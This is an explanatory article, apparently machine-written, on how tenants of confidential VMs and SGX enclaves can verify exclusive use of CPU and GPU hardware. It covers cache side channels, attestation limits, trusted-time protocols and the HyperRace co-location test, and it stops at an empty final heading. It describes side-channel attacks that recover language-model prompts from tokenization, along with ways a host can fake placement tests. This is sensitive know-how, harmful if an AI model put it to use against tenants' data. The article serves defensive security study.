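# Verifying that a trusted execution environment has its hardware to itself, on CPUs, GPUs and other AI accelerators

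## What a tenant needs to check, and why the host cannot be asked

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor protects a program's memory and execution from all other software on the same computer, including the operating system. Cloud customers use TEEs to run programs on rented machines without having to trust the machines' owner. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before it leaves the chip, blocks outside programs from reading the TEE's memory, and can sign a statement of what is running inside.

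An enclave is a TEE that covers part of one process. Intel built enclaves into its processors as Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and programmers who use them have to split an application into a small trusted part and an untrusted remainder. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) covers a whole virtual machine, including the operating system, so customers can move existing software into it unchanged. Intel sells this as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD sells it as Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Arm has specified its own version, the Confidential Compute Architecture.

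The designs have come to guard against more threats over time. AMD's first version, in 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and an extension in 2017 did the same for its registers. Both assumed that the hypervisor (the program that divides a physical machine among virtual ones) might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP, described in the white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020), trusts only the chip, the security processor on it and the virtual machine itself. It treats everything else as malicious and possibly working together: the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, other virtual machines and any device on the PCI bus.

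Most of those untrusted items belong to the host, which is the physical machine plus the operating system, hypervisor and firmware that its operator controls. The tenant is the customer whose workload runs on the host.

### What the host still controls

Even with encryption, the operator still runs the machine. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a kernel document by Reshetova and Bilbao, engineers at Intel and AMD, states that the host keeps full control over a guest's resources and can withdraw them at any time.

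- Scheduling: the host picks the physical core that runs each thread, the moment it runs, and whatever runs beside it.
- Interrupts: the host can stop a TEE at any point. In SGX an interrupt or fault forces an asynchronous enclave exit (AEX), in which the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and gives the core back to the operating system. SEV-SNP can restrict which interrupts the host injects into a guest, but AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain the core.
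- Page tables: these map the addresses a program uses to physical memory, usually in pages of 4 kB. A hypervisor can unmap a page of an SEV-SNP guest and learn when the guest next touches it. TDX puts the tables in the care of a software module that Intel signs, yet the host can ask that module to block a range of addresses and receives notice of the next access.
- Speed: the host sets the CPU frequency, can disable caching, and can slow a program by crowding the caches.
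- Devices and time: the host connects the guest to its disks, network cards and GPUs, real or virtual, and can supply it with a false time.

An ordinary program can find out where it is running by querying the operating system or running an instruction that returns the current processor's number, but neither method reliably shows a tenant whether it has the hardware to itself. *Racing in Hyperspace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the options for SGX and found none that worked. Enclave code could not execute the instruction that describes the processor, and the instructions that return a processor number read it from a register that the operating system fills. A confidential VM has a similar problem because it sees virtual processors, and the hypervisor decides which physical core each one runs on. Singh's presentation of SEV-SNP for AMD lists protection against a hypervisor that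 misreports hardware capabilities. That protection covers the chip's features, but not which customer is running on the next core at a given moment. Only the host can readily report that, and the tenant has no reason to trust its report.

### Caches, coherence and simultaneous multithreading

The tenant's remaining option is to measure timing, because programs that use the same hardware affect one another's speed. The most useful of these effects occur in caches.

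A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Each core normally has its own level 1 (L1) and level 2 (L2) caches. All the cores on the chip, or in some designs a group of them, share a larger level 3 (L3) cache, also called the last-level cache. Reading data from the L1 cache takes a few clock cycles, while reading it from main memory takes hundreds. Data moves in 64-byte blocks called lines, and a line's address determines which small group of cache slots, called a set, can hold it.

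Suppose a clinic's program runs in a confidential VM and reads one line of a table if a patient's test is positive and another if it is negative. The two lines map to different sets of the L3 cache, and a neighbouring program on another core has already filled both sets with its own data. When the clinic's program reads its line, the cache evicts some of the neighbour's data to make room. The neighbour then rereads its data and finds one set slower than the other, which reveals the test result without decrypting anything. Researchers call this technique Prime+Probe. A tenant can use it too, by filling the cache and checking later for missing data, which is evidence that somebody else is using the chip.

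Several caches can hold copies of the same line, so processors need a rule for keeping the copies consistent. Intel's rule, as Chen and colleagues describe it, gives each copy one of four states. A copy is Modified if it has been changed and is the only valid one, Exclusive if it is unchanged and is the only cached copy, Shared if other caches may hold the line too, and Invalid if it is out of date. Before a core writes to a Shared or Invalid line, it sends a message that invalidates the copies in other cores' caches and waits for them to acknowledge. Meanwhile, the write waits in a store buffer, and the core can read the new value from there.

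These messages take time, and how much depends on distance. Two threads on one core pass a value through the same L1 cache without any messages, while threads on different cores must go through the invalidation procedure. A tenant can therefore learn something about where the host has put two threads by measuring how fast they exchange values.

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, lets two threads run on one core, which appears to software as two logical cores. Each logical core has its own registers and store buffer, but they share the L1 and L2 caches, the arithmetic units, the branch predictor (which guesses the path a program will take) and the buffer of recent address translations for data. In 2018, Chen and colleagues considered an attacker on the sibling thread uniquely threatening to enclaves. Such an attacker gets a clear signal and does not need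 to interrupt the victim, so a defence that counts AEXs does not detect it. They described leaks across cores, through the L3 cache, as noisier and harder to exploit. Later attacks have weakened that assessment of cross-core leaks.

### What the vendors leave out

TEE vendors do not promise to stop these leaks. Intel's overview of the SGX developer kit says that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks". A side channel is any indirect effect, such as timing, that reveals what a program is doing. AMD's 2020 white paper leaves defending against these attacks to developers of sensitive code, and Singh's slides list Prime+Probe and page faults among the things SEV-SNP does not prevent. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 excluded attacks that reveal memory access patterns, though it acknowledged that the risk was known.

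Recent research has not changed what AMD treats as out of scope. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that records page and cache activity from unmodified SEV-SNP guests. It reports leaks in three kinds of privacy software, including a private database lookup and a system that counts popular items across many users' phones. In a February 2026 bulletin, also titled *SNPeek*, AMD classed every technique in the paper as known, documented and out of scope. AMD has since taken the same position on *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, where the host exploits its controls for dividing cache space and memory bandwidth among guests.

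Vendors have limited some of the ways a host can spy on a guest. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the hypervisor, and TDX includes a countermeasure against a host that advances a guest one instruction at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues' survey found that cache and page-level leakage was still possible on the Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

For AI companies, the contents of a TEE can include model weights, which are expensive to train, as well as users' prompts and private training data. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft's Azure among the firms that already run AI inside TEEs, Meta for message processing in WhatsApp. The paper also demonstrates an attack in which a malicious host observes an unmodified TDX guest during tokenization, the step that splits a prompt into the numbered fragments a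 language model works on. The tokenizer looks fragments up in a table, so the memory it touches depends on the text. A single recording of those accesses was enough to recover most of a prompt, even though the guest's memory stayed encrypted throughout. Intel, in an announcement also titled *TDXRay* (2026), described the method as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and referred developers to its guidance on writing resistant software.

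Intel and AMD have a reasonable case that software should prevent these leaks. If a program's memory accesses and running time do not depend on its secrets, observing the cache does not reveal them, and cryptographic libraries have used such code for years. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer on the same principle, with a slowdown they considered acceptable. But it is hard to protect a whole language-model server this way, because it is a large program assembled from other people's libraries, and each repair closes one leak that somebody has already found. *SparSEEty* (2026) uses side channels, including page accesses, to extract tokens from a different part of the serving software, which saves work by skipping inactive parts of the model. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) attacks the step that turns the model's output back into text. Its targets are locally hosted models outside TEEs, and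 it relies partly on library code that attacker and victim share in memory, so it would probably not work against a confidential VM without changes. Still, repairing only the tokenizer would leave that step unrepaired.

Placement is a second defence, because an attacker cannot read a cache it does not share. In the talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, NVIDIA engineer Kaiser (2026) recommends one tenant per machine, on the ground that the cache, bus and scheduler lie outside every tenant's attestation. He wrongly presents the TDXRay attack as one tenant reading another's prompt; the attacker in the paper is the host. Giving each tenant its own machine removes the other tenants but leaves the operator's software on the same caches. It also does not prevent page-table attacks, since a host can block pages and wait for faults without sharing a cache with its victim. Exclusive hardware is still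 worth having and checking, but a tenant who has it also depends on careful code.

### What an attestation report establishes

The hardware is the only source of evidence on the machine that the host cannot simply dictate. An attestation report states what code and configuration a TEE is running, and is signed with a key held in the hardware.

A verifier, usually the customer's own software, starts the exchange by sending a nonce, a random number used only once. In TDX, the program inside the confidential VM puts the nonce in a 64-byte field of the report, often hashed together with a public key the program has just generated. The platform adds a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the VM's initial state, hashes of software loaded since, and the version numbers of the trusted firmware. A special-purpose Intel enclave then signs the report. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn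 and colleagues, 2025), another Intel enclave certifies the signing key with a key derived from the individual processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key.

The verifier follows this chain back to Intel and checks that the nonce is its own, which rules out an old report. It compares the hashes with those of the software it expects and rejects outdated firmware. The user sends no data until these checks pass, and then encrypts it so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

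If all this succeeds, the customer knows what code is running and that a genuine processor is running it. Rezabek and colleagues stress that the report certifies the code but not where it is running. It also contains little information about who else is using the hardware. According to Chen and colleagues, SGX reports did not cover whether Hyper-Threading was on, though documentation from enclaive, a confidential-computing vendor, notes that an SEV-SNP guest can require that SMT be disabled. Reports include some platform identifiers, but they don't list the other programs using the platform's caches.

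### Four questions about placement

Many of these workloads also use a GPU. NVIDIA builds its GPUs from blocks of arithmetic units called streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor runs many threads at once and has its own small, fast memory. Device memory is the GPU's main memory, which holds a model's weights and working data during a computation. PCIe is the general-purpose link that connects GPUs, disks and network cards to the CPU. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster link, used mainly to connect GPUs directly to each other. The operator may assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called passthrough, or divide it into partitions with a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

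"Is this hardware mine?" then turns out to be several questions, and the word co-residency, for two workloads on the same physical hardware, means little until somebody names the level: core, chip, GPU or machine. A tenant may want to know:

1. Do my two threads share a physical core?
2. Does anyone else use this chip or this machine?
3. Is the GPU I talk to mine alone?
4. Is the attested chip in the machine and building I expect?

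A company might run a medical chatbot in a confidential VM with a GPU attached. Suppose it starts two threads and a test shows that they share a physical core. That core has only two logical cores, so no one else can run on it while the two threads occupy both. Another customer's VM may still be running on the next core and using the same L3 cache.

Suppose the company then watches the L3 cache for a while and detects only its own activity. Many servers have two CPU chips, each with its own L3 cache. A second customer on the other chip would leave no trace in the cache the company is watching, and might also hold a partition of the same GPU. The company's result therefore applies to only one chip, not to the whole machine or the devices attached to it.

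The operator might instead give the tenant the entire GPU, including every streaming multiprocessor and all of the device memory. Other tenants then can't compute on the GPU, but prompts are still exposed before they reach it. Tokenization typically runs on the CPU, and Hornetz and colleagues recovered the text of prompts from that step.

A chip's location is independent of whether a tenant has it to itself. A chip in a well-guarded data centre, where the contract puts it, may be serving dozens of customers. The reverse case is more of a problem for the tenant. An operator could install a genuine server in a private room, give the tenant both threads of every core, an otherwise idle machine and an undivided GPU, and attach a probe to the memory bus. Every test for neighbours would correctly find none, despite the probe.

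In its 2020 white paper, AMD set aside attacks on a running memory bus as very complex and resource-intensive. By 2025, Rezabek and colleagues could cite working attacks that cost less than $1,000, some of which extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. The vendors' position has not changed. In its notice on *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, an attack that requires access to the motherboard, AMD announces no mitigation because its threat model excludes the attack. Attestation therefore assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware in the building where it is kept, but the attestation report gives no evidence about that building. An operator can also pass the verifier's nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere and return that chip's answer. In this relay attack, every signature is valid, but the machine that appears to be attested is not the one that answered.

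## Measuring time when the host controls the clock

Most tests for shared hardware work by telling one very short delay from another. In *Racing in Hyperspace*, Chen and colleagues measured these delays on a 3.4 GHz desktop Intel processor. Reading data took 4 clock cycles (roughly 1 nanosecond, or ns) from the L1 cache, 10 cycles (roughly 3 ns) from L2 and 40 cycles (roughly 12 ns) from L3. A value written on one core took about 190 cycles (roughly 56 ns) to become visible on another. A test of whether two threads share a core has to distinguish delays of a few nanoseconds from one of 56 ns. A test for a neighbour's traces in the L3 cache has to distinguish a 12 ns read from one that goes to main memory, which takes tens of nanoseconds longer.

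A clock that advances once per microsecond is too coarse to make either distinction from a single access. A test could time a million exchanges together and take the average, but that would hide the individual times, and the host could interrupt or move the threads during the test.

### The processor's own counter

Recent Intel processors have a timestamp counter (TSC), a register that goes up at a fixed rate regardless of core speed. If the counter runs at 2.9 GHz, each step lasts about a third of a nanosecond, which is more than fine enough for this purpose. Ordinary programs read it with a single instruction.

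The first version of SGX forbids RDTSC, the instruction that reads the processor's timestamp counter, inside an enclave. The enclave has to call untrusted code to read the counter, and that code can return any number. SGX2 allows the instruction, but Wang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *SvTPM*, still ruled out the counter as a clock because privileged software can manipulate its value. Each logical core has its own counter register, and the operating system can write a new value to it. A hypervisor can also apply an offset and a multiplier to every value that a virtual machine reads.

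*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping time inside enclaves, reports that the host cannot alter the counter while an SGX2 enclave runs without interruption, unless the hypervisor has set counter reads to trigger an exit. The host therefore makes its changes during an AEX, and a false multiplier stays in effect after the enclave resumes.

An enclave cannot trust the software clocks or timer interrupts, because the operating system controls them. Intel used to offer enclaves a trusted time function but deprecated it in 2020. Many machines contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own clock, but a verified timestamp from a TPM takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, and an attacker who owns the module can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. The host cannot control a remote time server, but it does control the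 network connection to it. *Detecting Privileged Side-Channel Attacks in Shielded Execution with Déjà Vu* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that the host can delay a server's reply for as long as it wants, and an enclave without a local clock cannot tell that the reply is old.

### A thread that counts

An enclave can instead use its own execution as a clock. One thread only increments a variable, continuously. Another thread reads the variable before and after the event being timed and subtracts the first value from the second. The variable is in enclave memory, so the host cannot read or change it.

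This works very well if the core runs at a constant speed. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, ran a counting thread on a core set to 3.5 GHz and checked it against the TSC 10,000 times, over intervals of about 5 milliseconds. The thread reached about 632,000 each time. After the researchers removed two outliers, the highest and lowest counts differed by only 10. Each count took about 8 nanoseconds, which is short enough to distinguish a transfer between cores from an exchange within one core.

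However, the count depends on the frequency of the counting thread's core, which the host sets. Suppose for simplicity that the thread adds one every clock cycle, though real ones are slower. At 3.4 GHz it counts 190 ticks during a cross-core transfer, so the tenant sets a threshold of 100 and treats any lower count as a sign of a shared core. The host then slows the counting thread's core to 0.8 GHz and leaves the two cores under test at full speed. The transfer still takes 190 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 56 ns, but the counting thread now completes only 56 × 0.8 ≈ 45 ticks in that time. This is below the threshold, so the tenant wrongly concludes that the two threads under test share a core, which is a missed detection.

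For this to work, the host has to slow only the counting core. Chen and colleagues measured about 250 ns for a cross-core transfer at 0.8 GHz. A counting thread also running at 0.8 GHz would record that as 200 ticks, close to the original 190.

Recalibrating the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the host can change the frequency again afterwards. On the same desktop processor, a change took between 20 and 70 microseconds, which is much longer than a single transfer but short enough to fit between the calibration and the test. The host can also interrupt the counting thread, which freezes the variable, so anything the other thread times during the interruption appears to take no time.

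### Déjà Vu's protected clock

Déjà Vu, the system in the 2017 paper, reveals most of these interruptions by detecting AEXs. A modified compiler adds code throughout an enclave program to time each short stretch of execution, and an unusually long stretch indicates that the host interrupted it. To measure these times, the enclave needs a clock that the host cannot secretly stop.

The clock relies on Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let a program group memory operations into a transaction that either completes in full or has no effect. If an interrupt arrives during a transaction, the processor aborts it and sends the program to a fallback routine, and not even the operating system can prevent this. The clock thread repeats the following steps:

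1. It opens a transaction and draws a random number from 1 to 8.
2. It runs a short delay loop that number of times, at about 30 cycles each.
3. It closes the transaction and adds the random number to the clock variable.
4. If the processor aborted the transaction, it skips that addition and adds one to a count of interruptions, which the application thread checks when it reads the clock.

The clock thread has to update the clock variable outside the transaction, because the application thread reads that variable constantly and each read would abort a transaction that had just written to it. This leaves the clock thread unprotected about 5% of the time, though the random number makes those moments hard for the host to predict. Chen and colleagues forced about 5,000 interruptions of the clock thread, and roughly 4% of them caused no abort.

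In a test of the frequency attack, with the clock's core at 0.8 GHz and the application's core at 2.6 GHz, Déjà Vu still detected more than 91% of the interruptions of the application thread, and more than 96% of its alarms were correct. Interruptions are easier to detect because they are long. Leaving and re-entering the enclave alone took about 78 ticks, or more than 2,000 cycles, and a real interruption also includes the kernel's work. A cross-core transfer of 190 cycles would last only about six ticks, and Déjà Vu's clock can lag by as many as eight. The clock can therefore give a placement test good evidence that its threads ran without interruption, but it can't time the transfer itself.

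Interruptions also happen for innocent reasons, and other programs on the machine can abort a transaction, so a tenant cannot treat every alarm as an attack. In one benchmark, 22% of the alarms about the clock thread were false. The host can also refuse to run the enclave, which the researchers left out of scope. *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX* (2022) argues that detectors that look for abnormal slowdowns assume an attacker who wants as many secret bits as possible, and may not work against one who settles for fewer. Intel has also deprecated TSX, so Déjà Vu's design has little future on new processors.

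### Triad and TriHaRd

More recent designs use AEX-Notify, an SGX feature that Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) developed. It runs code of the developer's choice whenever an enclave resumes after an interruption, so the enclave can account for the possibility that the host changed the TSC in the meantime.

Triad, a 2023 protocol, combines this feature with a network of several enclaves on different machines. The enclaves keep a common clock, and a trusted time server provides the reference.

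1. To calibrate, an enclave sends the server requests to wait for a set period, such as one second, before replying. It records how far the TSC advances and works out the number of steps per second.
2. A counting thread checks that the TSC keeps advancing at the same rate.
3. After an AEX, the enclave stops giving out timestamps and requests the time from the other enclaves. If a reply is later than its own last timestamp, it adopts that time. It contacts the server only if no other enclave can answer.

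The original Triad software is closed source, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne wrote their own version and attacked it. Their enclave calibrated itself by comparing immediate replies with replies that the server held back for one second. The messages were encrypted, but a host can tell the two kinds of reply apart by how long they take, and it can delay either kind.

In one attack, the host delayed the one-second replies by 100 ms. The enclave attributed 1.1 seconds' worth of counter steps to one second, so it estimated the counter's rate at 3,191 MHz instead of 2,900 MHz, and its clock lost 91 ms every second. When the host delayed the immediate replies instead, the enclave underestimated the rate and its clock gained 113 ms every second.

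The fast clock did more damage because Triad's enclaves always adopt the later time. Two enclaves with honest hosts jumped forward by about 35 ms when they first consulted the compromised one, then jumped again after further interruptions. A slow clock does not spread this way, and the slow enclave corrects itself whenever it consults the others. But it consults them only after an AEX, so the host can keep it slow by not interrupting it. Even with no attack, Bettinger and colleagues measured a drift of about 0.11 ms per second, while the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the usual way to set computer clocks, allows 0.015 ms per second. They ran all the enclaves on a single server, so the experiment shows that the attacks work but provides little evidence about drift in a real network.

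TriHaRd, by some of the same researchers, closes both routes. Its enclaves calibrate over much longer periods, such as 100 seconds, so a fixed delay matters less. They check their clocks against each other's but never adopt another enclave's time. Every 1.5 seconds, an enclave also stops giving out timestamps until it passes a new check, so the host gains nothing by not interrupting it. If the TSC jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption, the enclave registers an alarm.

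Bettinger and colleagues then tried to slow the clock of one of three TriHaRd enclaves. The host gave the enclave a slightly wrong frequency and pushed the TSC forward just before each check. The clock's error stayed within 130 microseconds, whereas Triad's clock lost 93 ms every second under a comparable attack. The attacked enclave could supply timestamps only 60% of the time, so the host can still degrade the service.

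TriHaRd also requires that fewer than half of the machines have malicious hosts. A tenant that rents all of its machines from one operator can't rely on that, because that operator controls every host.

These protocols suit leases, auctions and databases, where an error of a millisecond may be acceptable, but they are too slow to detect shared hardware. Obtaining a TriHaRd timestamp takes 0.14 to 1.4 microseconds, even from within the same enclave, while the transfer in the earlier example takes 0.056 microseconds.

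### Trusted time in confidential VMs

Tenants can put more trust in the timestamp counter (TSC) if they have a confidential VM, since both Intel and AMD now protect the counter in hardware. Intel's TDX gives each guest a virtual TSC. If the hypervisor shifts the counter while the guest is stopped, the processor returns an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the guest.

AMD's equivalent for SEV-SNP is SecureTSC. Juffinger, Neela and Gruss, in *Not So Secure TSC*, describe how a guest reads the time with this feature enabled. The processor takes the machine's own counter, multiplies it by a scale and adds an offset:

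guest time = machine counter × scale + offset

The hypervisor chooses the guest's frequency once, when it launches the guest. If the machine's counter runs at 3 GHz and the hypervisor requests 2 GHz, the scale is two-thirds. After that, the hypervisor cannot change the values the guest reads. The guest gets the scale and offset from AMD's security processor, so it does not need to trust the hypervisor for them. Juffinger and colleagues tested SecureTSC on an AMD EPYC server and confirmed that writing to the machine's counter did not affect the guest's time. Public clouds were still adopting the feature then. As a side effect, SecureTSC reveals how long the machine has been running, which can help a guest recognise it.

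With a trusted counter, slowing a core can only make a 56 ns transfer take longer. The host can still use this frequency attack to cause false alarms, but it can no longer avoid detection by making two cores look like one.

The host can pause the guest even if the counter is trusted. The counter keeps running during a pause, so if the host stops the guest between two readings, a read from the L1 cache can appear to take microseconds. The guest can discard a few such results as outliers, but frequent pauses could leave a test for neighbours too noisy to interpret.

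The host can also wait until a test finishes, pause the guest, and resume one of its virtual processors on a different core. The test's conclusion is then out of date, even though its measurements were accurate. A guest that checks the time often enough can notice the pause, but ordinary scheduling also causes pauses, and the guest cannot tell from a pause's length which core it is now using.

### Comparing two speeds

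An enclave without a trusted clock can compare two speeds that the host cannot change independently, instead of measuring time. In *Racing in Hyperspace*, Chen and colleagues lowered their processor from 3.4 to 0.8 GHz, and the operations they measured slowed by nearly the same factor. Simple instructions took 4.3 times as long, cache reads between 4.25 and 4.44 times, and transfers between cores 4.47 times.

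Suppose a piece of code takes 90 cycles at full speed and transferring a new value between cores takes 190, so the code finishes first. At 0.8 GHz, measured in full-speed cycles, the code takes about 390 and the transfer takes 850, so the code still finishes first, by a similar ratio. If the two threads share a core, the new value arrives well before the code ends, at either frequency. The enclave needs only the order in which the two finish, which it can get by checking whether the new value has arrived when the code ends.

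Chen and colleagues based their data-race test for two enclave threads on this comparison. The test also has to work when the host causes contention in the caches or disables them, which can slow the code and the transfer by different amounts.

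## Testing whether two enclave threads share a physical core

Chen and colleagues built their test into HyperRace, a compiler tool that protects SGX enclaves from programs on the sibling logical core. For every enclave thread that does real work, HyperRace adds a shadow thread in the same enclave that mostly runs an idle loop. The program requests that the operating system put both threads on one physical core. If the operating system does so, the two threads fill the core and no other program can run there.

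Turning Hyper-Threading off would also stop other programs from sharing the core, but it slows the processor, and an enclave cannot verify that the host has done it. Filling both logical cores with enclave threads also blocks attacks that cause no AEX. In one attack that the paper cites, a program on the sibling core keeps clearing the victim's stored address translations. When the victim next accesses memory, the processor has to read the page tables again and marks the page as used. The host can then read those marks without interrupting the enclave.

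A malicious operating system could put the shadow thread on a different core and run a spy program on the sibling hardware thread. The enclave therefore has to check that its two threads share a core before it handles any secret.

### Why a signal through the cache can be forged

An obvious check is to send a message through something that only threads on the same core share. Gruss and colleagues had outlined such a test, which uses Intel's memory transactions (TSX) and needs no clock. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the test works as follows:

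1. The receiving thread opens a transaction and writes to several memory blocks that all map to one set of the L1 cache. The processor has to keep these blocks in L1 until the transaction ends.
2. To send a 1, the other thread accesses another block that maps to the same set. This evicts one of the receiver's blocks and aborts the transaction.
3. To send a 0, it leaves that set alone.
4. The enclave counts how many bits arrived wrong.

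On the same core, 1.6% of the bits were wrong. On different cores the error rate was 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

Any program on the core can evict a block, and the receiver cannot identify which one did, so the host can fake a passing result. Suppose the host puts the sender on core 1 and the receiver on core 2, with a spy program on each core. The first spy monitors core 1's L1 cache and detects the sender's accesses. It passes each bit to the second spy, which makes the same kind of access on core 2. The receiver gets the right message, so the threads pass the test even though each shares a core with a spy, which the test was meant to rule out.

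Sending random bits does not help, because the spies relay whatever they observe. Gruss and colleagues recognised this and suggested choosing one of the 64 L1 cache sets at random for each bit. Chen and colleagues reply that a spy can monitor the entire L1 cache and learn both the chosen set and the bit. They argue this from how the cache works and report no working relay, so it is unclear how many errors a real one would introduce. Tests that time cache accesses have the same weakness and also need a trustworthy clock.

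### A race on a protected variable

HyperRace sends its signal through a variable in enclave memory. The host's programs cannot write to that memory, so a spy cannot forge or forward a value. The enclave then only has to check whether values pass between its threads quickly enough for the threads to be on one core.

HyperRace tests whether two threads share a core by deliberately creating a data race, which occurs when two threads use the same variable without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Programmers normally treat data races as bugs because the outcome depends on timing.

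In a simplified version of the test, thread A writes 0 to the variable, waits 10 cycles and reads it back, while thread B repeatedly writes 1 to the same variable. If the threads share a core, they share an L1 copy of the variable, and B writes to it so often that A almost always reads 1. A's store buffer may briefly supply A's own 0, but the processor discards it because the L1 copy has changed by the time the read completes. If the threads are on different cores, B's value takes much longer to reach A, so A reads back its own 0.

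This version relies on A's short wait, and a host that slowed A down enough could stretch the wait until B's value had time to arrive. In the full design, both threads write and read, and both have to receive the other's values. Each thread counts down through its own range of numbers, and the ranges do not overlap, so a thread can tell who wrote any number it reads. It repeats these steps:

1. Read the variable and check whether the number came from the other thread.
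2. Write its own next number.
3. Run padding instructions, then start again.

The two programs update their counts at slightly different points, but both write soon after reading, with a long gap before the next read. On an Intel Core i7-6700, the gap took up 95.9 of the 96.3 cycles in A's loop and 88.7 of the 98.7 cycles in B's. If the threads share a core, each thread's write almost always falls within the other's gap, and the other's next read returns the new value.

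The other thread's value also has to arrive before the gap ends. Chen and colleagues put the communication time at no more than about 12 cycles on one core and more than 190 between cores. The order is therefore

12 < 88.7 < 95.9 < 190

and a value arrives in time only if the threads share a core. In that case, the chance that a thread reads the other's value is roughly

own write-to-read gap ÷ length of the other thread's loop

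up to a maximum of 1. This predicts 95.9 ÷ 98.7 ≈ 97% for A and 88.7 ÷ 96.3 ≈ 92% for B. In the measurements on that processor, A and B passed 96.9% and 96.8% of the individual checks, so the formula was close for A and somewhat low for B.

HyperRace also requires the two threads to run at the same pace. A reading counts only if it continues the other thread's countdown from the previous reading. If B ran five times as fast as A, A would read only every fifth number and B would read the same number several times in a row, so most readings would not count. This rule prevents the host from gaining time by slowing only one thread. The code also avoids conditional branches when it updates its counts, because they would make the loop's running time vary.

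### Deciding from 256 rounds

The test runs in rounds, usually 256, and the threads synchronise before each one. Each round contains a series of readings, and each consecutive pair forms one check, which passes if both numbers came from the other thread and are in sequence. A few checks fail even on a shared core, so the enclave needs a rule for how many failures to accept.

Checks within a round depend on one another because the threads do not synchronise again until the round ends. HyperRace therefore puts the first check from every round in one group, the second check from every round in another, and so on. It treats the 256 checks in each group as statistically independent.

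Suppose a check passes with probability p = 0.969 when the threads share a core. The number of passes in a group then has

mean = 256 × 0.969 ≈ 248.1

standard deviation = √(256 × 0.969 × 0.031) ≈ 2.77

The tenant might accept a false alarm in 1% of tests. In a normal distribution, 1% of results fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 248.1 − 2.33 × 2.77 ≈ 241.6. The enclave rejects the placement if fewer than 242 of the 256 checks pass.

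Suppose the host has separated the threads but has raised the pass probability to 0.80. The mean number of passes is then 204.8 and the standard deviation is 6.4, so 242 passes is (242 − 204.8) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 5.8 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a missed detection in one group is about 3 in a billion. Chen and colleagues state only that it is below 0.01%.

The complete test passes if any of the groups passes, so it is more lenient than this calculation. With 100 groups, the probability of a missed detection could be up to 100 times higher, which is still less than one in a million. A bigger uncertainty is whether the checks are independent. They would be if the threads started each round at random moments, and HyperRace relies on small irregularities in the hardware to approximate this.

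### What the host can try

If the threads are on different cores, the host can pass the test only by making the gap between each thread's write and read longer than the time a value takes to arrive from the other core, while keeping the two threads at the same pace. Chen and colleagues considered a host that can lower the CPU frequency, cause cache contention or disable the caches.

Lowering the frequency of both cores does not help the host, because the gap and the transfer slow by nearly the same factor. If it slows only one core, the thread on the other core still has a gap of less than 100 cycles, and the two threads no longer keep pace with each other.

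If the host could keep the variable out of the private L1 and L2 caches by crowding them, both threads would have to read it from the L3 cache or main memory, which all the cores share. The new value would then not need to pass from one private cache to another. To prevent this, the padding in each loop reads the variable several times, bringing it back into the private caches about one cycle before the read that counts.

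One cycle is far too short for the host to evict the data from the cache again. Clearing one L1 set and one L2 set takes at least 10 × (w − 1) + 40 cycles, where w is the number of lines in an L2 set, or 70 cycles with four lines. Clearing an L3 set takes at least 40 cycles per line, or 640 cycles for a set of 16. The host can also use an instruction that flushes the caches completely, but this takes about a million cycles, and the caches continue to fill while it runs. Tests that ran during a flush gave their normal results.

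Disabling the caches is a more serious attack, because every access then goes to main memory and all the gaps become very long. HyperRace counters it by giving the two threads different padding. A's padding contains empty instructions and ordinary reads. B's padding pairs each read with an LFENCE instruction, which makes the processor finish earlier reads before it continues.

With caching disabled, ordinary instructions took about 1,000 times as long, but a read followed by LFENCE took only 153 times as long, because it was already slow with caching on. As a result, A's loop grew from 96 to about 135,000 cycles and B's from 99 to about 25,700. B completed five loops for every one of A's, so the threads failed the pace requirement.

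The host might then reduce the frequency of B's core to restore the balance. Let c be the factor by which it slows B relative to A. With caching disabled, the gaps are about 132,000 cycles for A and 13,400 for B, so the chances of reading the other thread's value become

A: 132,000 ÷ (25,700 × c) ≈ 5.1 ÷ c

B: (13,400 × c) ÷ 135,000 ≈ 0.099 × c

Slowing B raises B's chance of passing a check but lowers A's. Multiplying the two chances cancels c and leaves about 0.51, so the host can't raise both above √0.51, or about 71%. At 71%, a thread would pass an average of 183 checks out of 256, about eight standard deviations short of 242.

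The test machine could not even have made the two chances equal. That requires c ≈ 7.2, but lowering the frequency from 3.4 to 0.8 GHz gives only 4.25. If running times scale with the frequency, B's chance would then be about 42%.

The host could do better by changing the frequency within a single loop, which would stretch the gap but not the rest. With caching enabled this is impossible, because a loop lasts about 0.03 microseconds and a frequency change took at least 20 microseconds on the test machine. With caching disabled, A's loop lasts about 40 microseconds at full speed and B's about 8. Chen and colleagues call such an attack "very difficult, if not impossible", but this is the weakest part of their analysis, because it depends on how fast one processor changes frequency, and another might do it faster.

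### Error rates and cost

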